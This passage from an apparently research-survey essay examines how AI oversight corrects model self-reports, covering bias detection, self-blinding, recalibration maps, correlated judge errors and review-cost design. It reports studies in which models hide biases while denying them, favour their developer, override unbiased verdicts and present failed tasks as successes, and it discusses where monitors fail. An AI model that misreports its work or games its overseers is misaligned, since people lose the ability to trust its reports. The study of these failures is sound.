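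*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared having a model review its own work in a new conversation with having a different model review it. The reviewers looked for 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. On F1, a score that combines how many of the errors a reviewer finds with how many of its findings are real, Claude scored 27.1% in the original conversation and 28.6% in a new one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Two reviews by Claude in new conversations together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

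The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the apparent advantage of using a different model may simply reflect that GPT-5.4 is the better reviewer. Planted errors are also a poor test of a shared blind spot, because Claude had no particular tendency to make them. The small difference between reviews in the same conversation and reviews in a new one is especially uncertain, because Song had to exclude one set of same-conversation reviews whose text appeared almost entirely in the script that saved the results.

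### Influences that no single answer reveals

Some biases leave no sign in a model's answer, so reviewing the answer cannot reveal them. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) studies decisions about loans, job candidates and university applicants. It defines an *unverbalized bias* as a factor that systematically changes a model's decisions but that the model rarely cites in its reasoning.

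To find such biases, one language model reads a sample of applications and suggests attributes that might affect the decision. Another writes two versions of each application that differ only in one attribute, such as the applicant's religion. The researchers then give both versions to the model under test and count the pairs in which its decision changes. If n₁ pairs change in favor of the attribute and n₂ change against it, McNemar's test uses

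χ² = (n₁ − n₂)² / (n₁ + n₂)

The method ignores pairs with the same decision because they show no sign of influence. If 60 decisions flip one way and 30 the other, χ² is 10, and a value at least that large would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time. The method requires stronger evidence when it tests more attributes, since some would otherwise pass by luck. It also discards an attribute if the model cites it in more than 30% of the flipped decisions.

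All seven models tested had at least one bias that they did not mention in explaining their decisions. In 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from majority religions. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed with the applicant's religion. In one pair of applications, it called the debt-to-income ratio a decisive problem in one version and said that good credit outweighed the same ratio in the other.

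Either explanation would look reasonable to anyone who saw only that application, including Claude. A model rereading its decision would find a real financial fact and a plausible weighting of it. Detecting the bias requires comparing the two versions, and the model was given only one.

The method seems fairly reliable for the biases it tests. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to favor particular attributes, the method detected 34 of the 40 planted biases and never got the direction wrong. It is less reliable at deciding what counts as citing an attribute, where its judgments matched human annotators' 84% of the time.

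Newer models have similar biases on questions with no clear right answer. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate came out above a threshold and to a bad cause if it did not, or the reverse. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet would land on the good side half the time:

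bias = 2 × (share of estimates on the good side − 0.5)

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, so around 90% of their estimates helped the good cause. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16. In one case, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its estimate down to 36 million, while repeatedly describing it as honest and independent of the bet.

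Claude models also gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, their developer, than when the user named another company. They often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected their estimate.

Betley and colleagues developed most of these tests on Claude models, so the results don't rank companies fairly. The results also don't show why a model denies its bias. The model may be trying to give a fair estimate and be unable to detect that it has failed, or its training may have penalized admitting bias. In the first case, rewarding honesty would not help much, just as OpenAI's confessions missed mistakes that the model had not detected.

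### Asking a blinded copy

If a bias comes from something the model has read, one remedy is to ask a copy that hasn't read it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) begins by testing whether a model can simulate that copy. Christian and Mazor wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, and made eight versions of each with different combinations of race and gender. A ninth version left out both and used "they."

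The researchers measured, in log-odds, how far a model's answer moved from its answer to the ninth version. A distance of 1.34 is the difference between a 50% and a 79% chance of saying yes, and 5.46 is the difference between 50% and 99.6%.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
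| Consider only a version without them, shown after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Both models did poorly at identifying what they would have decided without the information, and every instruction moved their decisions further from that. The instructions did reduce some of the average differences between groups, and the last one left no measurable difference. But they also changed how readily the models approved any applicant, so an applicant could still get a different decision from the one a blinded model would have made.

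Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool that sends a prompt to a new copy of the same model. Race and gender can't influence the copy if the prompt leaves them out. When the researchers supplied the copy's answer to a properly redacted prompt, the models usually followed it. Their decisions no longer differed significantly between groups and were closer to the blinded decisions than with any of the instructions.

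Comparing a model's judgment with that of a copy that never saw the biasing information can count as self-correction, since the copy has the same weights and nobody supplies labels or another model's opinion. But the correction comes from comparing two conversations, which the model in the first conversation couldn't do by thinking harder. In that respect, the copy is an external monitor.

The copy can correct only for the influence of facts that someone has left out of its prompt. It shares any bias in the weights that doesn't depend on those facts. For example, if the model reports 90% confidence in answers that are right 70% of the time, the copy does too.

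Someone must also decide what to leave out of the prompts. GPT-4.1 never named the person's race or gender in the prompts it wrote for the copy. But when the instruction was to ignore race and gender, it left gendered pronouns in 33% of its prompts, and Qwen left them in 78%.

Betley and colleagues found a similar difference between coding agents. They asked the agents to choose the best of several answers in a file that labeled each answer with a model's name, although one model had written them all. The agents favored answers labeled with the names of stronger models. Telling the agents to load only the columns needed for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex. Telling them which columns to load removed it in both.

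### Evidence that the model can reinterpret

Good evidence may not fully correct a model's bias if the model itself decides how to interpret it. Christian and Mazor tested this with disputes between the user and another person, such as roommates arguing over dishes. A blinded copy of the model judged each dispute without knowing which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favored the user and 76% of the time when it didn't, so some bias toward the user remained. Christian and Mazor take this as a sign that the models were sometimes knowingly biased, since they had seen an unbiased verdict. The record of the call to the copy at least lets an outsider see when the model overrode the verdict.

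A test of random choice shows the same problem more plainly. Betley and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to choose at random between two leisure activities for a group of friends. How often it chose an activity correlated at 0.82 with how much it said it liked that activity. Giving it a clock that showed microseconds lowered the correlation only to 0.53. The model could have decided in advance that an even last digit meant the first activity, but it often read the clock first and then chose a rule that favored the activity it preferred.

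A coin-flip tool lowered the correlation to 0.14. The clock and the coin are equally good sources of randomness, but heads already has an obvious meaning, which leaves the model less room for interpretation. The narrow image check may have worked partly for the same reason, since a fixed rule connected the observation to the verdict. A correction that lets the model decide what to do with outside evidence may remove less bias than one that fixes in advance what each result means.

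### What models can correct themselves

The argument from shared judgment implies that self-correction fails when s is close to 1, but several results suggest that s isn't always close to 1.

In Christian and Mazor's first experiment, the models sometimes chose to blind themselves by calling a copy of themselves. They almost never did this when the prompt contained no race or gender information, and rarely without an instruction to be fair. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen called a copy in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. These rates are low, but the models had not been trained to use the tool, and they showed some grasp of when their judgment might be compromised. However, an instruction not to discriminate produced almost no calls, and in the disputes with users the models rarely used the tool and often gave the copy too little information.

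Some models also disclose biases that others leave out. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In the giraffe test, Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often wrote that they were aiming for an estimate that would help the good cause. A monitor that reads the reasoning could catch these cases, even though the models still gave the biased answer.

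More reasoning can help too. At their highest reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias in the random-choice test and were less biased in the giraffe test than at a lower setting. Khullar and colleagues found no such benefit for self-attribution. This may be because a model can easily recognize and work around a preference for one activity, while leniency toward its own patch affects the judgment it would use to look for a problem.

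*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for prompted self-correction. Three models chose the better of two answers in the presence of misleading cues, such as greater length or invented citations. Each model then checked its choice for a bias named in the prompt and decided again. This improved the results in 20 of the 21 combinations of three models and seven biases, by as much as 15 percentage points. An 8-billion-parameter critic, trained to detect four of the seven biases, made the results worse in five of nine tests on the other three. A critic trained on all seven would probably have done better, but a person can describe a new bias in a prompt much faster than they can collect training data on it.

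Naming the bias accounted for a good part of the gain. Claude Opus 4.6 improved by an average of about 1.8 points across the seven biases when asked to look for "any systematic bias," compared with 3.1 when the prompt named the right one. The name contains no labels, but it is still outside evidence because it identifies which of the model's preferences to distrust.

The remaining failures seem to occur because the model reviews its choice with the same judgment that produced it. Claude chose wrongly in 106 cases where the false answer cited invented authorities. Self-examination corrected 28 of these, while a warning before the first judgment corrected 62. Claude typically recognized that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still concluded that its original choice had been unbiased. A warning works before the model has made a choice to justify, so it may be the better option when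 someone can anticipate the bias.

### What an outsider misses

An external reviewer can share the model's bias. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, had other models review the reasoning of Qwen2.5-72B on questions that contained misleading cues. When the cue was a false appeal to experts, GPT-4o's review raised accuracy from 66.5% to 82.8%. When the cue was a user's wrong opinion, GPT-4o's review lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 64.0%, because GPT-4o also tends to agree with users. GLM-5's review raised accuracy to 89.0% with that same cue.

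A model that resisted a bias when answering by itself did not always catch it in another model's work. On questions with false appeals to experts, Kimi-K2.5 was 82.0% accurate by itself, but accuracy was only 50.0% when it reviewed Qwen's reasoning. Choosing the best reviewer for each bias gave 88.4% accuracy overall, compared with 82.4% for the best single reviewer. But this requires knowing which bias is present, which is often what the overseer is trying to find out.

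Paired tests can also find only the biases that someone thinks to test for. Arcuschin and colleagues automated this step with a system that uses a language model to suggest attributes to test. It suggested some that earlier researchers had not tested, such as fluency in Spanish and the formality of an application. But if that model has the same blind spot as the model under test, neither will suggest the attribute. People can add suggestions, but they also overlook some attributes.

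An external recalibrator also lacks outcomes to check the model's estimates against, since nobody knows the true number of spots on all giraffes. Training has the same problem. Betley and colleagues point out that a reward for unbiased estimates is hard to design when there is no correct answer and the bias appears only across many responses.

Paired tests don't need labels, because the name of the company in a prompt shouldn't affect the chance of a crash, whatever that chance is. But they measure only the difference between two answers, both of which may be wrong. If a model overestimates the risk of a crash by ten points for every company, a paired test won't detect the error, and the outcome that would reveal it won't be known for five years.

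## Which correction survives a change of task, model or incentive?

The most serious objection to external correction is that a fitted map records how a model's reports related to outcomes on past cases. If that relation changes, the map keeps applying the old correction, and the corrected numbers look as trustworthy as before. A model trained to calibrate its own reports might adapt better, because it computes its confidence separately for each question. But that training also uses particular tasks and a particular reward, so the model's calibration can go out of date too.

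An outdated map can still help. Suppose it subtracts b points from every report, and the model's overconfidence on the new cases is b′ points. The remaining error is

|b′ − b|

which is smaller than b′ as long as b is less than 2b′. A map that turns 90% into 70% is still useful on a task where the model is 15 points overconfident, because it leaves the reports only 5 points too low. If the model is just 5 points overconfident, the same map leaves them 15 points too low. Outdated maps therefore do the most harm to models that need the least correction.

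### A new task

Ma and colleagues fitted maps on one set of math problems and applied them unchanged to another, again using token probabilities as the confidence. An isotonic map fitted on the easier GSM8K problems lowered Llama-3.1-8B's ECE on GSMHard from 0.622 to 0.413, but one fitted on GSMHard raised its ECE on GSM8K from 0.166 to 0.355. These changes are roughly what Llama's overconfidence would lead us to expect. It is about 62 points on GSMHard and 17 on GSM8K, so the GSM8K map corrected too little and the GSMHard map too much. Isotonic maps for Qwen3-4B showed the same pattern.

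Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested far more transfers. They had language models judge how likely answers in eight areas, including math, code and summaries, were to be right. They fitted each map on 24 labeled answers from one area, applied it to another, and compared it with a map fitted on 16 labeled answers from the new area. The table covers 448 transfers with eight small models as judges.

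| Map | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt, from another area | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic, from another area | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature, from another area | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature, from all seven other areas | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt, 16 labels from the new area | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature, 16 labels from the new area | −0.171 | 9% |

Temperature scaling probably transfers better than Platt scaling because it only pulls reports toward 50%, while Platt scaling has a second parameter that also carries over the old task's accuracy. But these judges' raw reports had an average Brier score of 0.414, worse than the 0.25 they would get by always stating 50%, so much of the improvement may come simply from making extreme reports less extreme. Some of the harm may come from fitting maps on only 24 labels, about half of what Ma and colleagues found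 sufficient.

Better judges gained less from Platt maps fitted on another area. For four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, these maps made 55% of transfers worse. They also worsened Claude Sonnet 4.5's average Brier score, raising it by 0.052 from 0.232. A Platt map fitted on 16 labels from the new area lowered Claude's score by 0.052 and made no transfer worse.

A change in accuracy is a weak sign that a map no longer works. Its correlation with the map's effect was only 0.25, and 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Calibration can change even when accuracy doesn't. Suppose a judge gives half the answers a 25% chance of being right and the other half a 75% chance. On one task, those numbers are exactly right. On another, the answers given 25% are right 75% of the time, and those given 75% are right 25% of the time. Half the answers are right on both tasks, but the judge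 is perfectly calibrated on the first and off by 50 points on the second.

Trained calibration transfers fairly well in some experiments. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models on math problems to state their confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates how often it solves such a problem, and the reward compares this estimate with its success rate over several attempts. After answering, it estimates how likely that particular answer is to be right. The table gives the ECE of the second estimate on math and on three question sets from outside the training data.

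| Model | Math | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before calibration training | 0.208 | 0.419 | 0.276 | 0.720 |
| 7B, CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 |
| 30B, before calibration training | 0.137 | 0.248 | 0.298 | 0.887 |
| 30B, CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |

The 30B model was almost as well calibrated on GPQA's science questions as on math. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, both models got only about 5% right and remained overconfident by roughly 30 to 40 points. Transfer also depends on how the training works. When the researchers swapped the targets of the two estimates, ECE rose on all three outside sets for both models.

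CALIBER's tests don't include a fitted map. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison. Its method, CALM (unrelated to CallM, the method for judges), fine-tunes a model on known answers, with the training loss adjusted to spread the model's probability over more options. This makes the model less sure in general, which helps only if it was already overconfident. The paper trains the model on general instructions and tests it on multiple-choice questions, taking the probability of the chosen option as the confidence. The last column shows a temperature fitted on the same kind of question as the test.

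| Model | No correction | Temperature from elsewhere | CALM trained elsewhere | Temperature from the same kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 0.056 |

CALM had a lower ECE than the transferred temperature on three of the four models. A temperature fitted on the same kind of question as the test had a lower ECE than CALM on all four, even when CALM was also trained on that kind of question. Small differences mean little, because the last column comes from a separate sample of test questions and CALM's results for Llama and Mistral varied between runs. CALM also reduced Mistral's accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6%, whereas temperature scaling doesn't reduce accuracy.

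Xi and colleagues' isotonic map likewise worked only on familiar questions. But training the model doesn't guarantee that a correction will transfer. In the tests of CALM, another method that fine-tunes for calibration left Vicuna and OLMo worse calibrated than they were without correction.

Trained calibration therefore seems better for a task with no labels, and a new map seems better once some are available. But the methods compared with CALM in the last column had 1,000 labeled questions. A more useful test for most users would compare a trained model on a new task with a map fitted on 16 or 50 labels from that task.

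### Refitting a map without labels

Collecting even 16 labels may be difficult when outcomes take years to arrive or need an expert to judge. Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task from unlabeled cases alone. Suppose every report on the new task is identical, and the share of correct answers could be either a quarter or three-quarters. The unlabeled data would look the same either way, so any method would have to produce the same number, which would be wrong by at least 25 points in one of the two cases.

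Label-free methods therefore need an assumption about what correct answers look like. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, assume that a model tends to repeat its right answers. They have the model answer each calibration question twice, record whether the two answers match, and fit an isotonic map from its confidence to the rate of agreement. The model then needs to answer each new question only once.

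Across 36 combinations of model and task, this lowered the average ECE of token probabilities from 0.197 to 0.069. A similar method that used correctness labels reached 0.051. The correction helped less when the calibration questions came from another task or language, with an average ECE of 0.134 compared with 0.175 for no correction. Applying a map fitted on one set of math problems to another set raised the ECE from 0.101 to 0.140. A version that also learned from the model's activations transferred better, with an average ECE of 0.110.

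The assumption fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. The two answers then always agree, so the map treats the error as near-certain knowledge.

### A new version of the model

A map can also go wrong because the model has improved. The Platt map in the earlier example turned 0.95 into 0.60. Suppose an update fixes the overconfidence, and the model now honestly states 0.60 for those answers. The log-odds of 0.60 are 0.405, and the old map gives

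σ(0.389 × 0.405 − 0.740) = σ(−0.582) ≈ 0.36

This is *double correction*. The developer and the customer each reasonably adjusted for the same bias, and the result is 24 points too low. A system that passes uncertain answers to a person would now pass on many it could have handled.

The easiest warning sign to spot is a change in the raw reports, which can be noticed without labels. If their average drops from 0.95 to 0.60 on the day of an update, something has changed, but the drop doesn't show what. The new version might be more honest, or it might be worse at the task and still overconfident. If it were right only 36% of the time, the old map's output of 0.36 would still be correct.

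A small set of labeled answers can show whether the old map still applies. Among 50 answers reported at 0.60, about 30 should be right if the model is honest, but the old map predicts 18. If the map were correct, 30 or more would be right less than once in 1,000 tries. At 60% accuracy, the raw reports also have a better Brier score (0.24) than the corrected ones (0.30). When reports cover a range of confidence levels, one can also refit the map. A slope near 1 and an intercept near 0 mean that the reports no longer need correcting.

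Ma and colleagues' experiments suggest that a correction fitted to one model can make a very different model's calibration much worse. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B needed a temperature of 3.90 and Llama-3.1-8B only 1.82. Applying Qwen's temperature to Llama raised Llama's ECE from 0.166 to about 0.82, which equals Llama's accuracy, so the correction had apparently pushed Llama's confidence almost to zero. This temperature rescales the scores of all possible next tokens, so it can push confidence below 0.5. Llama's maps made almost no difference to Qwen on the same problems. On GSMHard, where both models were very overconfident, each model's maps helped the other. Successive versions of one model are presumably more alike than Llama and Qwen, but the study didn't test them.

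A trained correction avoids this mismatch only if the developer repeats the training for each version and checks the result. The check matters because repeating the same training can produce models that differ widely in candor, as Feng and colleagues found. If an update weakens the correction, customers may be unable to tell until they compare reports with outcomes themselves.

### A calibration set from the wrong source

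The labels themselves can mislead if they come from the wrong kind of work. Take the judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, which turned an 80% pass rate into a true rate of 72.7%. Suppose the developer measured those figures on other models' answers, but the judge is now grading its own. Because models tend to be lenient toward work they have just produced, its specificity there might be only 0.45. The correct calculation is then

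θ = (0.80 + 0.45 − 1) / (0.45 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625

The developer's correction removes less than half of the judge's error. It also looks rigorous, which may discourage anyone from checking further.

The size of this mistake depends on how good the judge seemed to be. Let J be the measured sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is the denominator of the original formula. If the measured specificity is too high by e, the estimate is too high by

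(1 − θ) × e / J

In the example, this is 0.375 × 0.15 / 0.55, or about 10 points. If J were 0.20, the same mistake in specificity would add 28 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which this problem reverses a comparison between two models. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38). The table shows the estimated difference, with positive numbers favoring Gemma.

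| Method | Estimated difference, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Division formula, one graded sample for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Division formula, a sample for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, a sample for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing one graded sample produced a far larger error than making no correction. Using separate samples stopped the division formula from giving falsely certain results, but its interval became too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the right winner but exaggerated its lead. Fiedler advises treating every estimate with caution when the judge is this poor, instead of choosing the most favorable one.

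Comparing J between models gives some warning. The difference was obvious in biology, but on math questions it was small enough to be due to chance. The two models were almost equally accurate on math, yet the shared sample still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The check also needs graded answers from both models, which takes much of the labor that sharing a sample was supposed to save.

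### Corrected scores that feed back into training

A map fitted on past reports assumes that the correction doesn't affect how the model reports. That assumption can fail if a developer uses the corrected scores as a reward.

Suppose a model's reward depends on how accurate its confidence is after the recalibrator corrects it. If the recalibrator turns 0.95 into 0.60, a model that is right 60% of the time gets the highest reward by stating 0.95. Training then preserves the overconfidence that the recalibrator was meant to remove, and the raw report misleads anyone who reads it.

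If training instead rewards higher corrected confidence, it pushes the model's raw reports upward. The developer can refit the map to bring the average back down, but the next round of training raises the reports again. Eventually the model may report the highest confidence for almost every answer. The corrected reports could then match the average accuracy without separating right answers from wrong ones.

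Similarly, a reward based on a monitor's verdict favors both good work and work whose faults the monitor misses. Training a model to be calibrated has a related problem, since Højmark and colleagues found that a model's honesty can come to depend on what it believes its grader rewards. An external correction that is never used in the reward at least gives the model no new reason to change its reports.

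### Errors that an outside model shares

Replacing self-checks with another model's checks helps only if the two models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even from different companies.

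A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading marks the wrong answer as right, so it overrates weaker models. It can also mark a stronger model's right answer as wrong. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it grades.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that AI judges favor models whose answers resemble their own, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged Qwen2.5-7B right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B right 67% of the time, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as models become more capable, so the problem may be greater for newer systems.

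Adding more judges doesn't solve it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth less than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independent judges would have been expected to do this less than once. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

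The right answer in that test was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be on questions where people also disagree. However, Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only a small part of the gap on this set. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar loss, with ten judges worth about 3.5 independent ones. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models also repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper judge that wasn't a language model.

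A common remedy is to choose a checker from another family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may achieve little. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that two models accept, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they will both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while using a checker that accepts only 10% of false claims, at the original correlation, reduces it to 6.3%. In tests that used probes to read the models' judgments from their activations, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell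 only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly. Accuracy may therefore be a better guide than model family when choosing a checker.

Some shared errors can be detected without labels. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72, they must share an error, because both claims can't be true. But if both accept only the false claim, their agreement looks the same as agreement on the truth. After adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues could confirm 30–78% of the shared errors in the models' written verdicts from such contradictions.

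A monitor without labels can only check a model's reports against its own judgment, so errors they share go undetected. A recalibrator fitted on labels compares reports with outcomes. If a model and its monitor both assign 90% confidence to answers that are right 70% of the time, the labels reveal the gap and the recalibrator can lower the reported confidence to 70%. It still can't identify which answers are wrong, and its advantage disappears if the labels come from a third model that makes the same mistakes.

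Detecting individual errors that models share requires an outside model trained on labels, much as correctness models are trained on graded answers. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims among those that two models had accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on the kinds of claims it had trained on, but about 0.65 on new datasets.

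## What each view implies for the design of oversight

People who oversee an AI system mostly use its reports to decide whether to accept an answer or pay someone to check it. The costs of that decision determine how accurate the reports need to be and how much is worth spending to correct them.

### When to accept an answer without review

Suppose a review costs 1 unit and always catches an error, while an error that nobody catches costs 20. If an answer has a chance p of being right, accepting it costs 20(1 − p) on average. Accepting is cheaper than reviewing only if

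20(1 − p) < 1, which means p > 0.95

Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.97 in an answer. At face value, the expected loss from accepting the answer is 0.03 × 20 = 0.6, so it passes without review. The Platt map from the earlier example, with a slope of 0.389 and an intercept of −0.740, lowers 0.97 to about 0.65. If the map is right, the expected loss is about 0.35 × 20 = 7, and the answer should go to review.

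Under this map, the corrected report reaches 0.95 only when the raw report exceeds 0.9999, so nearly every answer goes to review. Reviewing that many answers still has a far lower average cost than accepting them all. The table gives the average cost per answer for a model that is right 65% of the time. In the third row, a better report separates answers that are 97% likely to be right from those that are 33% likely.

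| Report | Review costs 1 | Review costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw 0.97 on every answer | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Corrected to 0.65 on every answer | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.97 on half, 0.33 on half | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Perfect separation of right and wrong | 0.35 | 1.75 |

When review is cheap, correcting the average saves 6 units per answer, and the better report saves only another 0.2. When review costs 5, the cutoff falls to 0.75, and the better report saves slightly more (2.2) than correcting the average (2.0). A simple map may therefore be enough for an overseer with cheap reviewers, while an overseer who relies on scarce experts has more reason to pay for a method that adds information about individual answers.

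Reviewers also miss errors. If a review catches a share r of them, accepting is cheaper when

p > 1 − 1/(20r)

At r = 0.5 the cutoff is 0.90 instead of 0.95. The answer at 0.65 should still go to review, which now costs 1 + 3.5 = 4.5 on average, compared with 7 for accepting it.

### Relying on the model's own reports

A developer who relies on self-correction needs to give the report its own place and its own reward, as OpenAI did with confessions. An experiment by Feng and colleagues suggests why a fixed place helps. After a failed attempt, their models nearly always reached a point where an admission could begin, but they differed widely in whether they made one. Inserting the paragraph break that preceded admissions in training made admissions more frequent and more consistent across models. Supplying the first few words of an admission had a larger effect. Adding a message that the attempt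 had failed did not make admissions more consistent. An overseer who requests a report every time doesn't depend on the model to start one.

The developer also has to test the model on outputs it has just produced, because ready-made examples can hide its leniency toward its own work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a way to do this before release. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past sessions, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had the new model write that turn instead. A monitor then checked for misbehavior and flagged lower-severity problems, such as overstated confidence and exaggerated success, in 13.62% of the tasks for GPT-6 Astra and 19.46% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

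This tests a new model on realistic work, but the labels come from a monitor, so the test can't reveal errors that the monitor also makes. A simpler test is to cause a known failure and check whether the model reports it. OpenAI gave its models tasks that would normally require a web search, disabled the search tool, and counted how often the final message didn't mention that the tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol omitted this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

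Testing one trained model reveals little about the training procedure, because disclosure rates in the main experiment by Feng and colleagues had a standard deviation of 18.9 points across runs. The difference between two runs of the same procedure would therefore have a standard deviation of about 27 points, so a developer who changes the procedure and sees disclosure rise by 20 points may be seeing only random variation. Averaging five runs of each version would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to about 12 points. Few developers can afford to fully train a large model five times, but they could repeat only the last stage of training or use a smaller model. They would still have to test the model they release, since that is the one people will use.

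Outside labels are necessary because this kind of failure is easy to mistake for success. If a model admits fewer failures after an update, it may be failing less or disclosing less. The overseer should therefore track admissions as a share of the failures known from logs, tests or human grading. Feng and colleagues found that across 19 runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of failures that the model presented as successes ranged from 2% to 59%.

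This design puts most of the work on the developer. Customers don't have to correct reports, but they can't inspect the reward or repeat the training, so they have to trust the developer's tests or label some answers themselves.

### Relying on a recalibrator

An external recalibrator moves the work to whoever runs it, and most of that work is labeling. If a model is right a share p of the time, the 95% margin of error from n randomly chosen labels is about

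1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If accuracy is 65%, 100 labels are enough to estimate it to within about 9 percentage points, and 400 to within about 5. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

For the answer in the example, 100 labels are plenty, because even 74% is far below the 95% cutoff. Showing that a group of answers is safe to accept is much harder. An overseer who wants to be 95% confident that at least 95% of the group is right needs 59 labeled answers in a row without an error. A group that is 97% right would pass this test only about one time in six. If the overseer instead uses about 630 labels and allows up to 22 errors, that group's chance of passing rises to about 80%.

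Reviews can supply labels, but if only low-confidence answers go to review, the map gets no new labels for accepted answers, where a mistake costs 20. The overseer should therefore also review a random sample of accepted answers. If the system accepts 10,000 answers a month, reviewing 2% of them gives 200 labels and adds an average of 0.02 to the cost of each accepted answer.

The map also needs refitting whenever the model changes. OpenAI's method of replaying saved tasks could reduce that work, because a program can grade the new version's answers before release if the tasks have an answer key.

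Whoever runs the recalibration map should store the raw report, the corrected report and the version of the map. If the developer fixes the model's overconfidence, the old map will correct for it a second time, which is hard to notice without the raw reports. Reversing a Platt map recovers the raw number, but isotonic regression can merge different raw numbers into one corrected number, which can't be undone.

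The developer should keep some labeled cases out of both training the model and fitting the recalibrator, and use them to test the corrected reports. This matters especially for the combined approach, which uses outcomes to train the model's own reports, because a model may look well calibrated on questions it trained on and still be overconfident on others.

When a map fails, a gap appears between corrected confidence and accuracy in the random sample. With 100 new labels at 65% accuracy, the gap has to reach about 9 points before it can be distinguished from chance. An overseer with few labels may therefore apply a map for a long time without noticing that it is 5 points off.

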